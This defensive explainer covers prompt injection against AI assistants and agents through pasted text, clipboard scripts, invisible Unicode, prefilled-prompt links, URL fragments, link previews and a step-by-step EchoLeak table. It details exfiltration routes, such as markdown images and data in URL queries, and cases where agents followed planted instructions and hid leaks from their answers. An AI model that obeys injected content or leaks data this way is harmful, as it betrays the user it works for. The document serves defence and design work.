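# Defending AI systems against hostile instructions in pasted text, links, web pages and screen overlays

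## How outside content comes to act as an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a system that takes in text and generates more text. The attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the person or company using it. The term dates from 2022. Since then, developers have connected models to mailboxes, browsers, file stores and payment systems. A program that chooses its own next step and carries it out through such tools is called an agent. An agent that follows an injected instruction can send a private document to a stranger or move money.

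The text that causes problems often comes from neither the developer nor the user. Untrusted content here means any text or image that someone other than those two could have written or altered. A supplier's invoice therefore counts as untrusted content even if the supplier is honest.

Suppose a user asks an AI office assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. The assistant can read the user's mail, open web pages, see the screen, send mail and pay invoices. The user pastes in text from the supplier's message, including the amount, the bank details and a link to a billing page. When the assistant opens that page, a pop-up covers part of the invoice with a request to confirm new payment details. All of this may be genuine, but any of it could also come from someone trying to redirect the payment or copy the user's mailbox.

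### One string of text

An application rebuilds the model's input each time it calls the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The developer writes a system message with the job and any standing rules, and the user's request follows as a user message. The model returns either a written answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the history as a tool message and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a written answer. In the invoice case, the history would eventually include the developer's rules, the request with the pasted block inside it, a request to open the link, the text of the billing page, perhaps a screenshot showing the pop-up, and finally a request to pay.

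To request a payment, the model produces text in an agreed format that describes a tool call. The application then decides whether to run the call. Much of the later argument about defences depends on this separation between requesting an action and carrying it out.

Before each call, the application turns the whole history into a single string, which the model receives as a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The supplier's web page and the developer's rules are both tokens in the same sequence. Markers in the string show where each message begins and whether it came from the system, the user or a tool, but these markers are also tokens.

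*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the markers that separate speakers in a prompt to a formatting trick. Early users typed labels for the two speakers so that the model would answer a question instead of continuing with more questions. Developers replaced the typed labels with tags that the application inserts, and over time gave the tags more duties, including showing which text carries authority. They also train models to respect a ranking of instructions by source. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command in its account of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have an authority level, and these levels settle conflicts. But training only gives the model a tendency to follow the ranking, and nothing in the program stops a sentence on a web page from having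 the same effect as a sentence from the user.

Ye and colleagues tested how well the tendency holds by examining what the tags do inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to 200 real conversations. When a user's words were inside tags marking them as tool output, the classifier still gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. In 1,000 further trials, a web page contained a request for an agent to hand over a private file. The request succeeded 2% of the time in the group where it registered least like user text and 70% in the group where it registered most like it.

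These classifiers covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to the largest systems. The trained tendency also offers some protection. In a separate test by the same researchers, plain injected commands succeeded in only 0–2% of attempts against most models, though they succeeded 26% of the time against one. Success rates rose to 56–70% when the researchers added text that sounded like a more trusted source.

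*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined that separation for models that answer a single prompt, and gave a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. Whether anyone can build a capable model that provably meets such a definition remains open, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions. They add that strictly ignoring every instruction found in data would break much of what makes agents useful, such as learning to use a service from its documentation or following a link on a page. The line on the invoice giving the amount, the account and the due date is also an instruction in outside content, and the user is asking the model to act on it.

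### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's rules, perhaps to bypass a content restriction or extract the developer's hidden instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the system will read while working for someone else. That user is a victim of the attack and may never see the instructions.

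Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a test assistant on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and gave it tools to search, read the page the user had open, fetch web addresses, read and send mail, consult an address book and keep notes. These tools are close to the office assistant's, except that they don't include payments. A message in the inbox caused the assistant to send the same message to the user's contacts. Text that an injection had stored in the notes took effect again in a later session, after the researchers had reset the assistant. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the browser, and steered it with instructions hidden from the page's visitors. Bing Chat did not block prompts that arrived this way, though it blocked the same prompts when a user typed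 them. The test assistant's tools returned prepared content, and the researchers reported demonstrations without success rates. The work therefore established that the attack was possible on 2023 models, but gives little idea of how often it would succeed.

Their list of delivery routes includes pages that a search retrieves, emails sent directly to the target, and snippets that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into the chat. The pasted snippet fits neither category well, because it arrives in the user's own message, as a direct injection does, but a third party wrote it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, drop the distinction and call everything prompt injection. The distinction still seems worth keeping because it identifies whom the attack targets. It doesn't identify how the content got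 in, so it helps to have a separate term, "channel", for the route by which content reaches the model, such as a paste, a fetched page, an email or a screenshot.

### The attacker's position

In an indirect injection, the attacker can write or alter some of the content the assistant will read, but cannot change the assistant's code, the developer's system message or the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise assumes the attacker has no access to the model's internals and has not already broken in. Costa and colleagues also assume the attacker can observe the effects of some tool calls. This matters for exfiltration (sending private data to an attacker), because a request to a website the attacker runs can carry that data even if the assistant appears only to be reading a page.

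Costa and colleagues also assume that user messages are trustworthy. This is reasonable for a request the user typed, but it may be false for the text pasted into the invoice request. A defence that relies on this assumption would treat the supplier's words, or an impostor's, as the user's own.

An injection does harm only if the model reads the content, the content steers the model, and the assistant can do something damaging. Microsoft, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025), points out that any text given to a model is meant to influence its output. The company therefore counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. Course slides from UT Austin describe the same structure as an untrusted source paired with a dangerous sink. A sink is anything that can change or disclose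 something, such as a command line, a file store, or a network connection.

A test described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) met every condition for outside content to act as an instruction. OpenAI's automated attacker put an email in a user's inbox. The user asked the company's browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent came across the email while doing so. It then sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive and never wrote the out-of-office reply. If the agent had been able to draft mail but not send it, the letter would have remained a draft.

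### Why the problem differs from SQL injection

Security engineers have met a similar problem in databases. Many websites build a query in the database language SQL by joining their own commands to text that a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the developer supplies a command with a gap in it and passes the visitor's text separately. The database engine fills the gap with that text as a value, which it can never interpret as a command. Processors apply a comparable rule to memory, where a region can hold data that programs write or code that the machine runs, but not both.

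David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous. The cure for SQL injection works because a database treats commands and values differently, and engineers can enforce that distinction. A language model makes no such distinction internally and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Training a model to prefer instructions, marking which passages are data and scanning for suspicious text all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The office assistant, which has the authority to make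 payments, is such a deputy. Engineers can usually repair a classical confused deputy, but he describes a language model as "inherently confusable".

He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be mitigated as thoroughly as SQL injection. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model. He is worried partly because he sees developers building language models into applications much as they once built SQL into websites. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. Two weeks later OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in saying otherwise, wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams aimed at people.

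This argument is about how current models work, and it does not prove that no future model could keep instructions and data apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise offers only a conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, based on a long record of such defences failing. Some of the older fixes were also incomplete. The same paper notes that attackers got around the memory rule by stringing together existing code, but that the rule remains foundational.

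### Moving the guarantee out of the model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that the model will stay vulnerable but argue that the system around it need not be. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Ordinary software enforces this, so the guarantee does not depend on how the model responds to malicious text. In one of their designs, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model as an untrusted component throughout, much as an operating system treats a third-party program. Costa and colleagues have the application check each tool call against where the data behind it came from and how confidential that data is.

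David C would not object to much of this. He advises preferring safeguards that contain no language model, and he cites Beurer-Kellner and colleagues with approval. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. He and those who promise guarantees therefore disagree mostly about what counts as a fix. He denies that anyone can make the model immune, while they claim that attackers can be prevented from causing particular actions.

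In the invoice example, the supplier has no right to make payments from the user's account, so under the rule of thumb an assistant that has read the supplier's page may not make them either, and it cannot finish the task. If the assistant instead commits in advance to reading the invoice and paying it, a hostile page cannot add a step that forwards the mailbox, but it can still change the account number, because the number comes from the page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own example of a fixed plan to email someone a calendar, where an attacker can still rewrite the body of the email. A developer could protect the account number by taking it from a record of approved suppliers, but then the assistant could pay only those suppliers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately design agents that can do less, because they think a general-purpose agent built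 on the current class of models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

### Who wrote this, what does it say, and what may it cause?

Much confusion about defences comes from letting the answer to one of these questions stand in for the answer to another.

Who wrote a piece of content is a question about provenance, the record of where the content came from and how it was changed along the way. The channel is evidence about provenance, but it can mislead, as when a user's message contains pasted text that the user did not write. A browser at least has a record of the web address from which it loaded a script, whereas an agent often has no comparable record for an instruction it encounters partway through a task. Even a good record has limits because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts it, authentication establishes origin and not safety or correctness. A message that really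 did come from a supplier's mailbox may have been sent by a thief who has taken the mailbox over.

A reader or filter often cannot tell from the wording alone whether content is hostile. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that fraudsters use on people. For example, a polite notice of changed bank details contains no suspicious phrase, and honest suppliers send such notices too.

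The developer and the user should decide what outside content is allowed to cause, and they can do so before any of it arrives. They might rule that nothing on a web page can change the account an invoice is paid into, whoever wrote the page and however reasonable it sounds. To apply that rule, the application has to know which parts of its input came from a web page. It can use labels for this, which are machine-readable marks that record a piece of content's trust level or secrecy. If a pop-up on the billing page then gives a new account, the application can refuse the change without determining whether the pop-up is legitimate.

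## Pasted text and copied blocks

When a user pastes a supplier's message into the office assistant, the text becomes part of the user's own message and so carries the user's authority, whereas a page or email that the assistant fetches is at least marked as tool output.

That authority can also override the user's earlier instructions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an instruction in a later message replaces a conflicting one from an earlier message at the same level of authority. If the model mistakes a pasted line for the user's own, the line can cancel a rule the user typed earlier, such as never paying a new account without checking.

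### How a copied block can differ from what the user saw

The user may not have seen everything in the paste. When someone copies text from a web page, the browser notifies the page, and a script on the page can change what goes onto the clipboard. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack that Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, built this way in the spring of 2023. The user copies harmless text from the attacker's site, and the script adds an instruction to the end of it. When the user pastes the block into ChatGPT and sends it, the instruction tells ChatGPT to end its answer with a transparent image one pixel wide and to put material from the conversation into the image's web address. ChatGPT's site loaded images automatically, so the user's browser requested that address and delivered the material to the attacker's server. Another version of the instruction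 applied to every later answer in the chat, which sent the attacker each new prompt as the user wrote it.

Samoilenko gave no success rate and warned that the attack was harder than it sounded. The same text could work once and fail the next time because ChatGPT's output varied from run to run. Results also depended on where the instruction sat in the block and on the earlier topic of the chat. He found it easy to extract the user's previous prompts or code but very difficult to extract passwords. His work shows that the attack was possible against one product in March 2023, but gives little evidence of how often it would have worked. SecurityWeek reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger independently discovered the same weakness that spring.

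Willison (2023) linked to the paper in April and later added that OpenAI had begun to mitigate the problem in December. Restricting images closes one way for data to leave, but it does not address the altered clipboard. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that the company Permiso Security had found that ChatGPT's site automatically fetched images whose addresses came from a page the assistant had just summarised.

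Samoilenko advised users to glance over what they had copied. This can expose his own attack, because the added sentence is visible once pasted. It can also expose text that a page hides with styling, such as by matching the background colour. A user who selects the visible paragraphs also copies the hidden words, and a plain text box removes the styling and shows them. But a box that preserves formatting may keep them hidden, and few people will notice one extra sentence in a two-page paste.

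Looking over pasted text won't reveal invisible Unicode characters. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and some of its characters have no visible shape. One group, called tags, includes an invisible counterpart for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. An attacker can write a whole sentence in tags, and most programs will display nothing. The sentence can survive copying from an email or a document, and no script is needed. Whether the model can read it depends on the model and on what the application filters out beforehand. Other invisible characters have subtler effects. A zero-width space inside a word can stop a keyword filter from recognising it, and the controls used for right-to-left text in Arabic and Hebrew can make a line display in a different order from the one stored.

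### Text pasted into an AI browser's address bar

In an ordinary browser, a string pasted into the address bar leads to a page, a search or an error. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, released in October 2025, users could also type requests to the browser's agent there. Within days, Jordà (2025) reported for the security company NeuralTrust, in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, that an attacker could exploit the bar's acceptance of both addresses and requests.

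The attacker embeds an instruction in a string that looks like a web address but contains a deliberate mistake. The user copies the string and pastes it into the address bar, expecting a page to open. SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* explains that the browser treats the malformed address as plain text and passes it to the model. Atlas then handled it as "high-trust 'user intent' text", according to the NeuralTrust report quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Unlike someone who pastes a message into a chat, this user did not mean to tell the assistant anything.

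Jordà's report is a demonstration on the first release of Atlas by a company that sells AI security. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classes the flaw as an AI incident on the ground that harm was "either occurring or highly plausible", wording that does not identify a victim.

The flaw comes from the fallback, so a browser maker can remove it without trying to detect hostile wording. If a string starts like a web address but the browser cannot parse it, the browser should show an error and stop. Other text is still ambiguous, because "cheap flights to Oslo" could be a search or a request to book a flight. A separate button for the agent removes the ambiguity, and a browser with a single box can ask the user before it sends pasted text to the agent. The same caution should apply to "copy link" buttons, since the page's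 author decides what they put on the clipboard.

### Receiving a paste

Browsers and operating systems report a paste as a separate event from typing, so an application can tell exactly which characters in a message came from the clipboard, but only at the moment they arrive. The first step is therefore to store the pasted block as its own span, with a recorded start and end, and to keep an unaltered copy. Text that the user drags in from another window needs the same treatment. If the user later edits the span, for example to correct the spelling in a supplier's message, it should still be marked as pasted, because the user didn't write the rest of it, such as the supplier's bank details.

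Next the application records whatever the clipboard provides about where the block came from. On Windows, the clipboard format for web content has an optional field for the source page's address, which an installed program can read. An assistant that runs inside a web page generally gets only the plain text, a formatted version and any files. Even a full record covers only the last place the text was copied from. If the user copied the supplier's message from a webmail page, the address will be the webmail service's, which doesn't show who sent the message. Any program on the computer can also write to the clipboard and leave the field empty or put a false address in it. A recorded source can therefore justify more suspicion of some pastes, but it is only weak evidence that a paste can be trusted.

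The application must then clean the text before showing it to anyone. Standard Unicode normalisation replaces variant characters, such as wide Latin letters, with the usual ones, but it leaves tags and zero-width characters in place, so the application needs a separate rule for them. Deleting them all would damage legitimate text, because Persian spelling uses one zero-width character, many emoji use another to join their symbols, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tags. A workable rule allows these known uses, turns any other tags back into the letters they stand for, and replaces any other zero-width characters with a visible mark. The application should also tell the user about hidden text instead of silently deleting it, since a hidden sentence in an invoice, for example, is good evidence that someone has tampered with it. Comparing the plain and formatted versions of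 the paste may reveal further discrepancies, since a page script can set the two separately.

The user should then see the text as the model will receive it, in a box visibly separate from the typed request. Anything the cleaning uncovered should go at the top of the box, where a user who reads only the first two lines will find it. This protection is modest because it only gives the user a chance to notice an added sentence, and most users will probably skim.

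The last step is to label the pasted block. In the invoice case, the label might record that the user pasted the block at 10:42 from a webmail page, that cleaning exposed no hidden characters, and that nobody has verified the author. The application can also mark the span in the model's input with delimiters or an encoding, but it should keep the label in its own records. A label that exists only in the prompt is useful only if the model follows it, and the tests of role tags by Ye and colleagues give little reason to rely on that. With its own copy, the application can check whether the account number in a payment request came from the pasted span, however the model interpreted the text.

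An interface that merges the paste with the typed text loses this boundary, and nothing later in the system can restore it with certainty. The model has to infer where the user's typing ends, based on wording that the attacker may have chosen. A hostile block can end with a line that sounds like the user starting to type again. Costa and colleagues propose checking each tool call against the origin of the data behind it, but they assume that user messages are trusted, so this kind of check would count the supplier's account number as trusted too. After a loss, an investigator reading the log could not tell whether the user typed the new account number or pasted it.

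One drawback of separate capture is that users often paste their own notes and drafts, and the application will mark those as unverified too. This does little harm if the label means only that the origin is unknown and the user can type what the assistant should do with the block.

### Quoted text and attachments in the Model Spec

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec places tool outputs, file attachments, images and quoted text at the lowest level of its chain of command, "No Authority", whichever message contains them. Quoted text means text in quotation marks, YAML, JSON, XML or a special block named untrusted_text. The model must treat any instruction in this material as information, and may act on it only if somebody with authority has delegated that authority in unquoted text.

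The core of these rules dates from the first edition of the Model Spec in May 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that edition, quotes nearly the same rule on quoted text, attachments and tool outputs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that a September 2025 update clarified the handling of "implicitly quoted instructions", the part that matters most for pasted text. The entries for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to these rules, but both refer to small edits without listing them.

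Implicit quoting covers cases where a user pastes a block of text without quotation marks. The model should do its best to infer where the outside text begins and ends, then treat it as if the user had quoted it. The Model Spec says this is especially important when the user may not have noticed an instruction, as in a long, otherwise innocent message, or when carrying it out could have irreversible effects. In those cases, the model should ask before proceeding, if it can.

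In one of the document's worked examples, a user asks for help drafting an email to colleagues about an article on productivity and pastes in the article's five tips. After the tips, the pasted text includes a postscript with instructions for the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward any it finds to an outside address. In the approved response, the assistant drafts the email, mentions the postscript, and asks whether the user wants this done or copied the line from the web page by accident. It promises to send nothing unless the user asks again.

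Under these rules, a message's authority can depend on how it enters the conversation. A supplier's letter has no authority if it is attached or placed in quotation marks. If the user pastes the same letter into the text box without quotation marks, its authority depends on the model's guess about where the letter starts. An interface that turned every paste into an attachment or a marked block would remove the guesswork. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted data in untrusted_text blocks where these are available.

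Developers have not always been sure how to do that. In *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer described wrapping a user's input in a block of that name and asked whether the format was right. The model had refused to follow instructions inside the block, so the format appeared to work. Another participant pointed out that the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was older than the feature. Training on the label could therefore hardly explain the refusal.

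The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI states in it that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. It contains examples but no measurements, so it does not show how often a model can tell where unmarked pasted text begins and ends. The productivity article is an easy case because a request for social security numbers has nothing to do with time management. A note about new bank details in a supplier's message would be harder to detect because it fits the context.

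### Following, ignoring or asking

Two pastes that look similar to the application may need opposite treatment. In one case, the user pastes a colleague's checklist for processing invoices and types "follow these steps for the attached invoice". The steps are to enter the amount in a spreadsheet, save a copy to a folder and tell the budget holder. In the other, the user pastes the supplier's message and types "please deal with this". The message contains requests to pay into a new account by Friday and to send a copy of the last three statements to the supplier's auditor.

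The assistant should generally follow the checklist. The user's typed sentence shows that they are delegating authority to the pasted text, as the Model Spec allows, and an assistant that ignored the steps would be useless for the job. Asking about each step would take the user longer than doing the work by hand. Following the checklist still carries some risk, because a script on the page where the colleague published it could have added a fourth step. The user delegated authority to the steps they believed they had copied. If the interface displayed all four steps and the user then pressed send, the delegation is more credible, though still weak for a step that forwards mail to a stranger.

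Delegation can also be partial. In another example from the Model Spec, a developer gives a shop's assistant a customer's quoted preferences and tells it to use them for style only. The preferences include a particular closing phrase and any shipping discount the customer wants. The correct response uses the phrase and refuses the discount. A user could limit the checklist in the same way, by typing an instruction to follow the steps but send nothing outside the company.

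If the assistant follows the supplier's message, the user could lose the full value of the invoice and expose three bank statements. If it ignores everything that reads like an instruction, it will miss the amount and due date, which the user wants dealt with. The assistant can avoid some of these problems by using the message as information for the user's task, not as a source of new tasks. It can prepare a payment for the stated amount and date, take the account from the company's record of approved suppliers, and leave the bank statements alone. But "please deal with this" barely specifies a task. The user may want the invoice paid, a reply drafted, or only an opinion on whether the request is genuine.

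So the assistant has to ask, and the wording matters. "Shall I go ahead?" invites a yes. The assistant can ask a better question by explaining that the account in the message ends in 4471, that the one in the company's record ends in 0926, and that the new number appears only in the pasted text. Even then, the user may not know which is right and may approve the change because the message looks genuine. Often the safe way to check is to call the supplier on a number the company already had.

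A rough calculation shows when a question is worth the interruption. Suppose a wrong payment would lose £5,000 and a question costs the user about £1 of time. If the user would catch every false instruction when asked, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a false instruction exceeds 1 in 5,000. If the user would catch only half of them, the threshold rises to 1 in 2,500, so asking is still worthwhile for almost any change of account. By the same calculation, a spreadsheet entry that takes a few seconds to undo is not worth a question.

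The share that users catch depends partly on how often the assistant asks for confirmation. The Model Spec warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions can train people to approve everything. If an assistant asks about the folder and the spreadsheet, the user is more likely to click through the question about the bank account. For tool outputs, the Model Spec recommends ignoring instructions clearly unrelated to the task, following those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and asking when an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects. The same approach suits pasted text if the application has kept it separate and can tell which instructions came from it.

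## Links: what they bring in and what they carry out

The supplier's message in the invoice example links to a billing page, and following the link creates two risks. Both the page and its address can bring hostile text into the model's input. The request can also carry private data out, because the site that receives it sees most of the address. Each risk needs its own check because either can occur without the other. For example, requesting a blank page can still send part of the user's mailbox to a stranger if the address contains that data.

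In a web address, the domain names the site and the path names a page on it. A query, which follows a question mark, can pass values to the site, such as an invoice number. A fragment, which follows a # sign, usually tells the browser which part of the page to show. The browser sends the path and the query to the site, but not the fragment.

### Links with a prompt already filled in

Many assistants let a link to their site include a prompt in the URL's query string. When someone clicks the link, the site opens with the prompt already in the input box, and some products run it immediately. The model receives the prompt as the user's message, even though whoever made the link wrote it. The Atlas browser similarly treated malformed addresses as the user's messages, but users had to paste them in rather than just click a link.

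Marketers already use these links. Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory, the facts and preferences it keeps between conversations. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products.

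The link typically sat behind a button marked "Summarize with AI". The prompt asked the assistant to write the summary the user wanted and then to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy. Site owners can generate the buttons with free tools, including a package called CiteMET.

The study counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or whether anyone received different advice as a result. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred. The risk is still worth taking seriously because a stored instruction can cause harm long after the click. For example, a note that a certain site is the authority on a supplier's bank details could affect a payment weeks later,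 when nothing in the conversation looks wrong.

Microsoft advises administrators to search mail and chat for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This should catch marketers who use off-the-shelf buttons, but a fraudster can choose other words. An application can instead require the user to confirm the exact entry before it saves anything to memory from a prompt that arrived in a link.

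Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a more damaging use of the same feature in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. Copilot ran the prompt from the link as soon as the page opened, inside the user's signed-in session. The prompt told Copilot to request a web address on the researchers' server that included the user's details. A safeguard could remove sensitive data from an address before Copilot requested it, but it covered only the first request. When the prompt told Copilot to make every request twice, Copilot removed a test phrase from the first address but sent it intact in the second. The server's replies then supplied further instructions, so nobody could tell from the original link what data the attacker would eventually seek. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab.

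Varonis sells data security, and its report demonstrates the attack but gives no success rate. According to BeyondMachines, Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. But in June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of flaws in that version's search feature. This attack also began with a prefilled link, which led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag it, The Next Web reported. Microsoft has fixed these flaws too, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of attackers using them.

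Extending the safeguard to every request was necessary, but a link could still submit a prompt as if the user had written it. Varonis recommends that vendors treat prefilled prompts as untrusted throughout the task, including repeated actions and follow-up requests. The assistant could decode the text, display and label it like pasted text, and wait for the user to press send.

### Text after the # sign

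A fragment, the part of a web address after the #, can hold any text, and the page usually loads normally if the text matches nothing on it. An attacker can take the address of a real bank's home page, add an instruction after the #, and send the link to a customer. The bank's server never receives the instruction. If the customer opens the link in a browser with a built-in assistant and asks about the page, the browser may give the assistant the full address, including the instruction.

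In *HashJack*, Simonovich (2025) tested this for the network security company Cato Networks on Perplexity's Comet browser, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome. The prompts could make all three assistants show false information or an attacker's link beside a genuine page. Comet, which can also take actions, loaded the attacker's URL in the background with the user's account details in it. The same prompts did not work on Claude for Chrome or Atlas. The tests used demonstration sites, and Simonovich gives no success rates.

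Perplexity's bug-reporting service first closed the report as having no identifiable security impact. Perplexity later rated it critical and applied its final fix on 18 November 2025. Microsoft reported a fix on 27 October. Google classed the behaviour as intended and low in severity, and had not changed it when Simonovich published on 25 November. In Google's product the attack produced only text and links, so the dispute is partly about whether misleading text counts as a security impact. It seems reasonable to count it, because a customer who rings a false support number has still been defrauded, and the bank's real address at the top of the window makes the number more believable.

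The simplest fix is to remove the fragment from the copy of the address that the model sees. The browser still needs the full address, because some web applications use the fragment to decide what to display. The path and query can hold sentences too, so an application could give the model only the domain and a short name such as "link 1". The application should log the full address in case someone later investigates, because the site's log won't contain the fragment.

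### Redirects and previews

A site can redirect the browser to another address, so the page the assistant reads may not belong to the owner of the domain the user saw. Many chat applications and assistants also generate link previews by fetching the title, description and an image for any link that appears in a conversation, so text from the page can enter the model's input before anyone decides to open it.

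Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested at eBay whether links could bring in hostile instructions and carry out data. They gave an agent a link and asked it to summarise the page, with a secret key already in its input. They placed instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text, and delivered the page either directly or through up to three redirects. The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 88% of 480 runs, and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. Redirects made almost no difference. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's written answer contained no sign of the attack.

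The 88% figure is weak evidence about current products because the agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, with almost no system prompt and with nothing removed from the page. The more useful result is that the agent's answers rarely revealed the leaks. A developer who tested it by reading its summaries would have missed nearly all of them, and would have needed a record of its network requests to find them.

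### How private data leaves in an address

Suppose the office assistant has read the user's mail and then finds an instruction on a web page to open an address on another site, with the latest bank balance in the query. The model writes the address with the balance filled in, and the application requests it. The site's server records the address in its log, as web servers routinely do, and the attacker reads the balance there. The data arrives even if the server returns an error message. The assistant can leak the balance this way with permission to read web pages, even if it has no permission to send mail.

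Links can carry data out even when the assistant has no browsing tool. The user may click a link in the assistant's answer, and the browser requests an image in the answer without a click, as it did in Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT in 2023. Assistants commonly write answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a short code stands for a link or an image, so any model that can write text can include an image from any address.

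Messaging apps also request links automatically. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, pointed to chatbots that post links in Slack or Discord. The chat service fetches the link to build a preview, which sends any data in the address to the linked site. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can use through Telegram, was exposed to this by default, so data could leave as soon as the agent replied.

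Where the request comes from also affects who can notice it. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers showed that an email with hidden text could make ChatGPT's Deep Research, which reads and reports on many sources, look up an employee's details and open a web address containing them. According to The Record, they wrote that the attack leaves no evidence at network level, so a company that relies on monitoring its office network can miss such a leak.

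### EchoLeak as a worked case

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending one email. The victim did not have to open the email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The security research group Aim Labs reported the chain to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May.

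*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Labs' own account of the steps. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) proposes defences, including several of the controls below. One of the protections, a content security policy, lists the domains from which a site allows the browser to load images and other material.

| Step | Protection in place and how the attack passed it | Control that would have stopped the step |
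|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question | None. The email had many sections headed with common workplace topics, so it matched many questions | Search internal sources only, unless the user asks about outside mail |
| The instructions reach the model | A classifier looked for injections. The email never mentioned AI and appeared to instruct its human reader | Keep outside mail out of any prompt that contains internal files |
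| The model copies the most sensitive item it can see into an address | None | Use secrecy labels to block internal data from addresses that outside content supplied |
| The answer includes the address | A filter removed ordinary external links. It missed a form of Markdown that puts the address on a separate line | Convert the answer to its final form, then check every address in it |
| The browser requests the address as an image | None beyond the same link filter, which also missed this form for images | Load no image that the model's answer specifies |
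| The request reaches the attacker | The content security policy blocked unknown domains. It allowed Microsoft Teams, where a service would fetch any address passed to it | Allow exact addresses instead of whole domains, and exclude services that fetch other addresses |
| The answer does not cite the email | Copilot normally named its sources. The email told its reader not to mention it | Have the application list the sources from its own retrieval records |

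The existing protections had some effect, because the attackers had to find a separate way round each one. The classifier would probably have caught a cruder email, the filter removed ordinary links, and the browser blocked images from unknown domains. But an attacker who can test the product can keep looking for ways round, and better wording alone got past the classifier. The controls on the address and the image request don't depend on recognising hostile wording, so they would have worked against both this email and a better-written one.

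Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and ran no experiments, so their mapping of controls to steps is an argument about what should work. They expect a list of allowed addresses to block the Teams route, but the list that failed included the Teams domain. To block that route, the list would have had to specify exact addresses, or at least specific pages.

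### Comparing the defences

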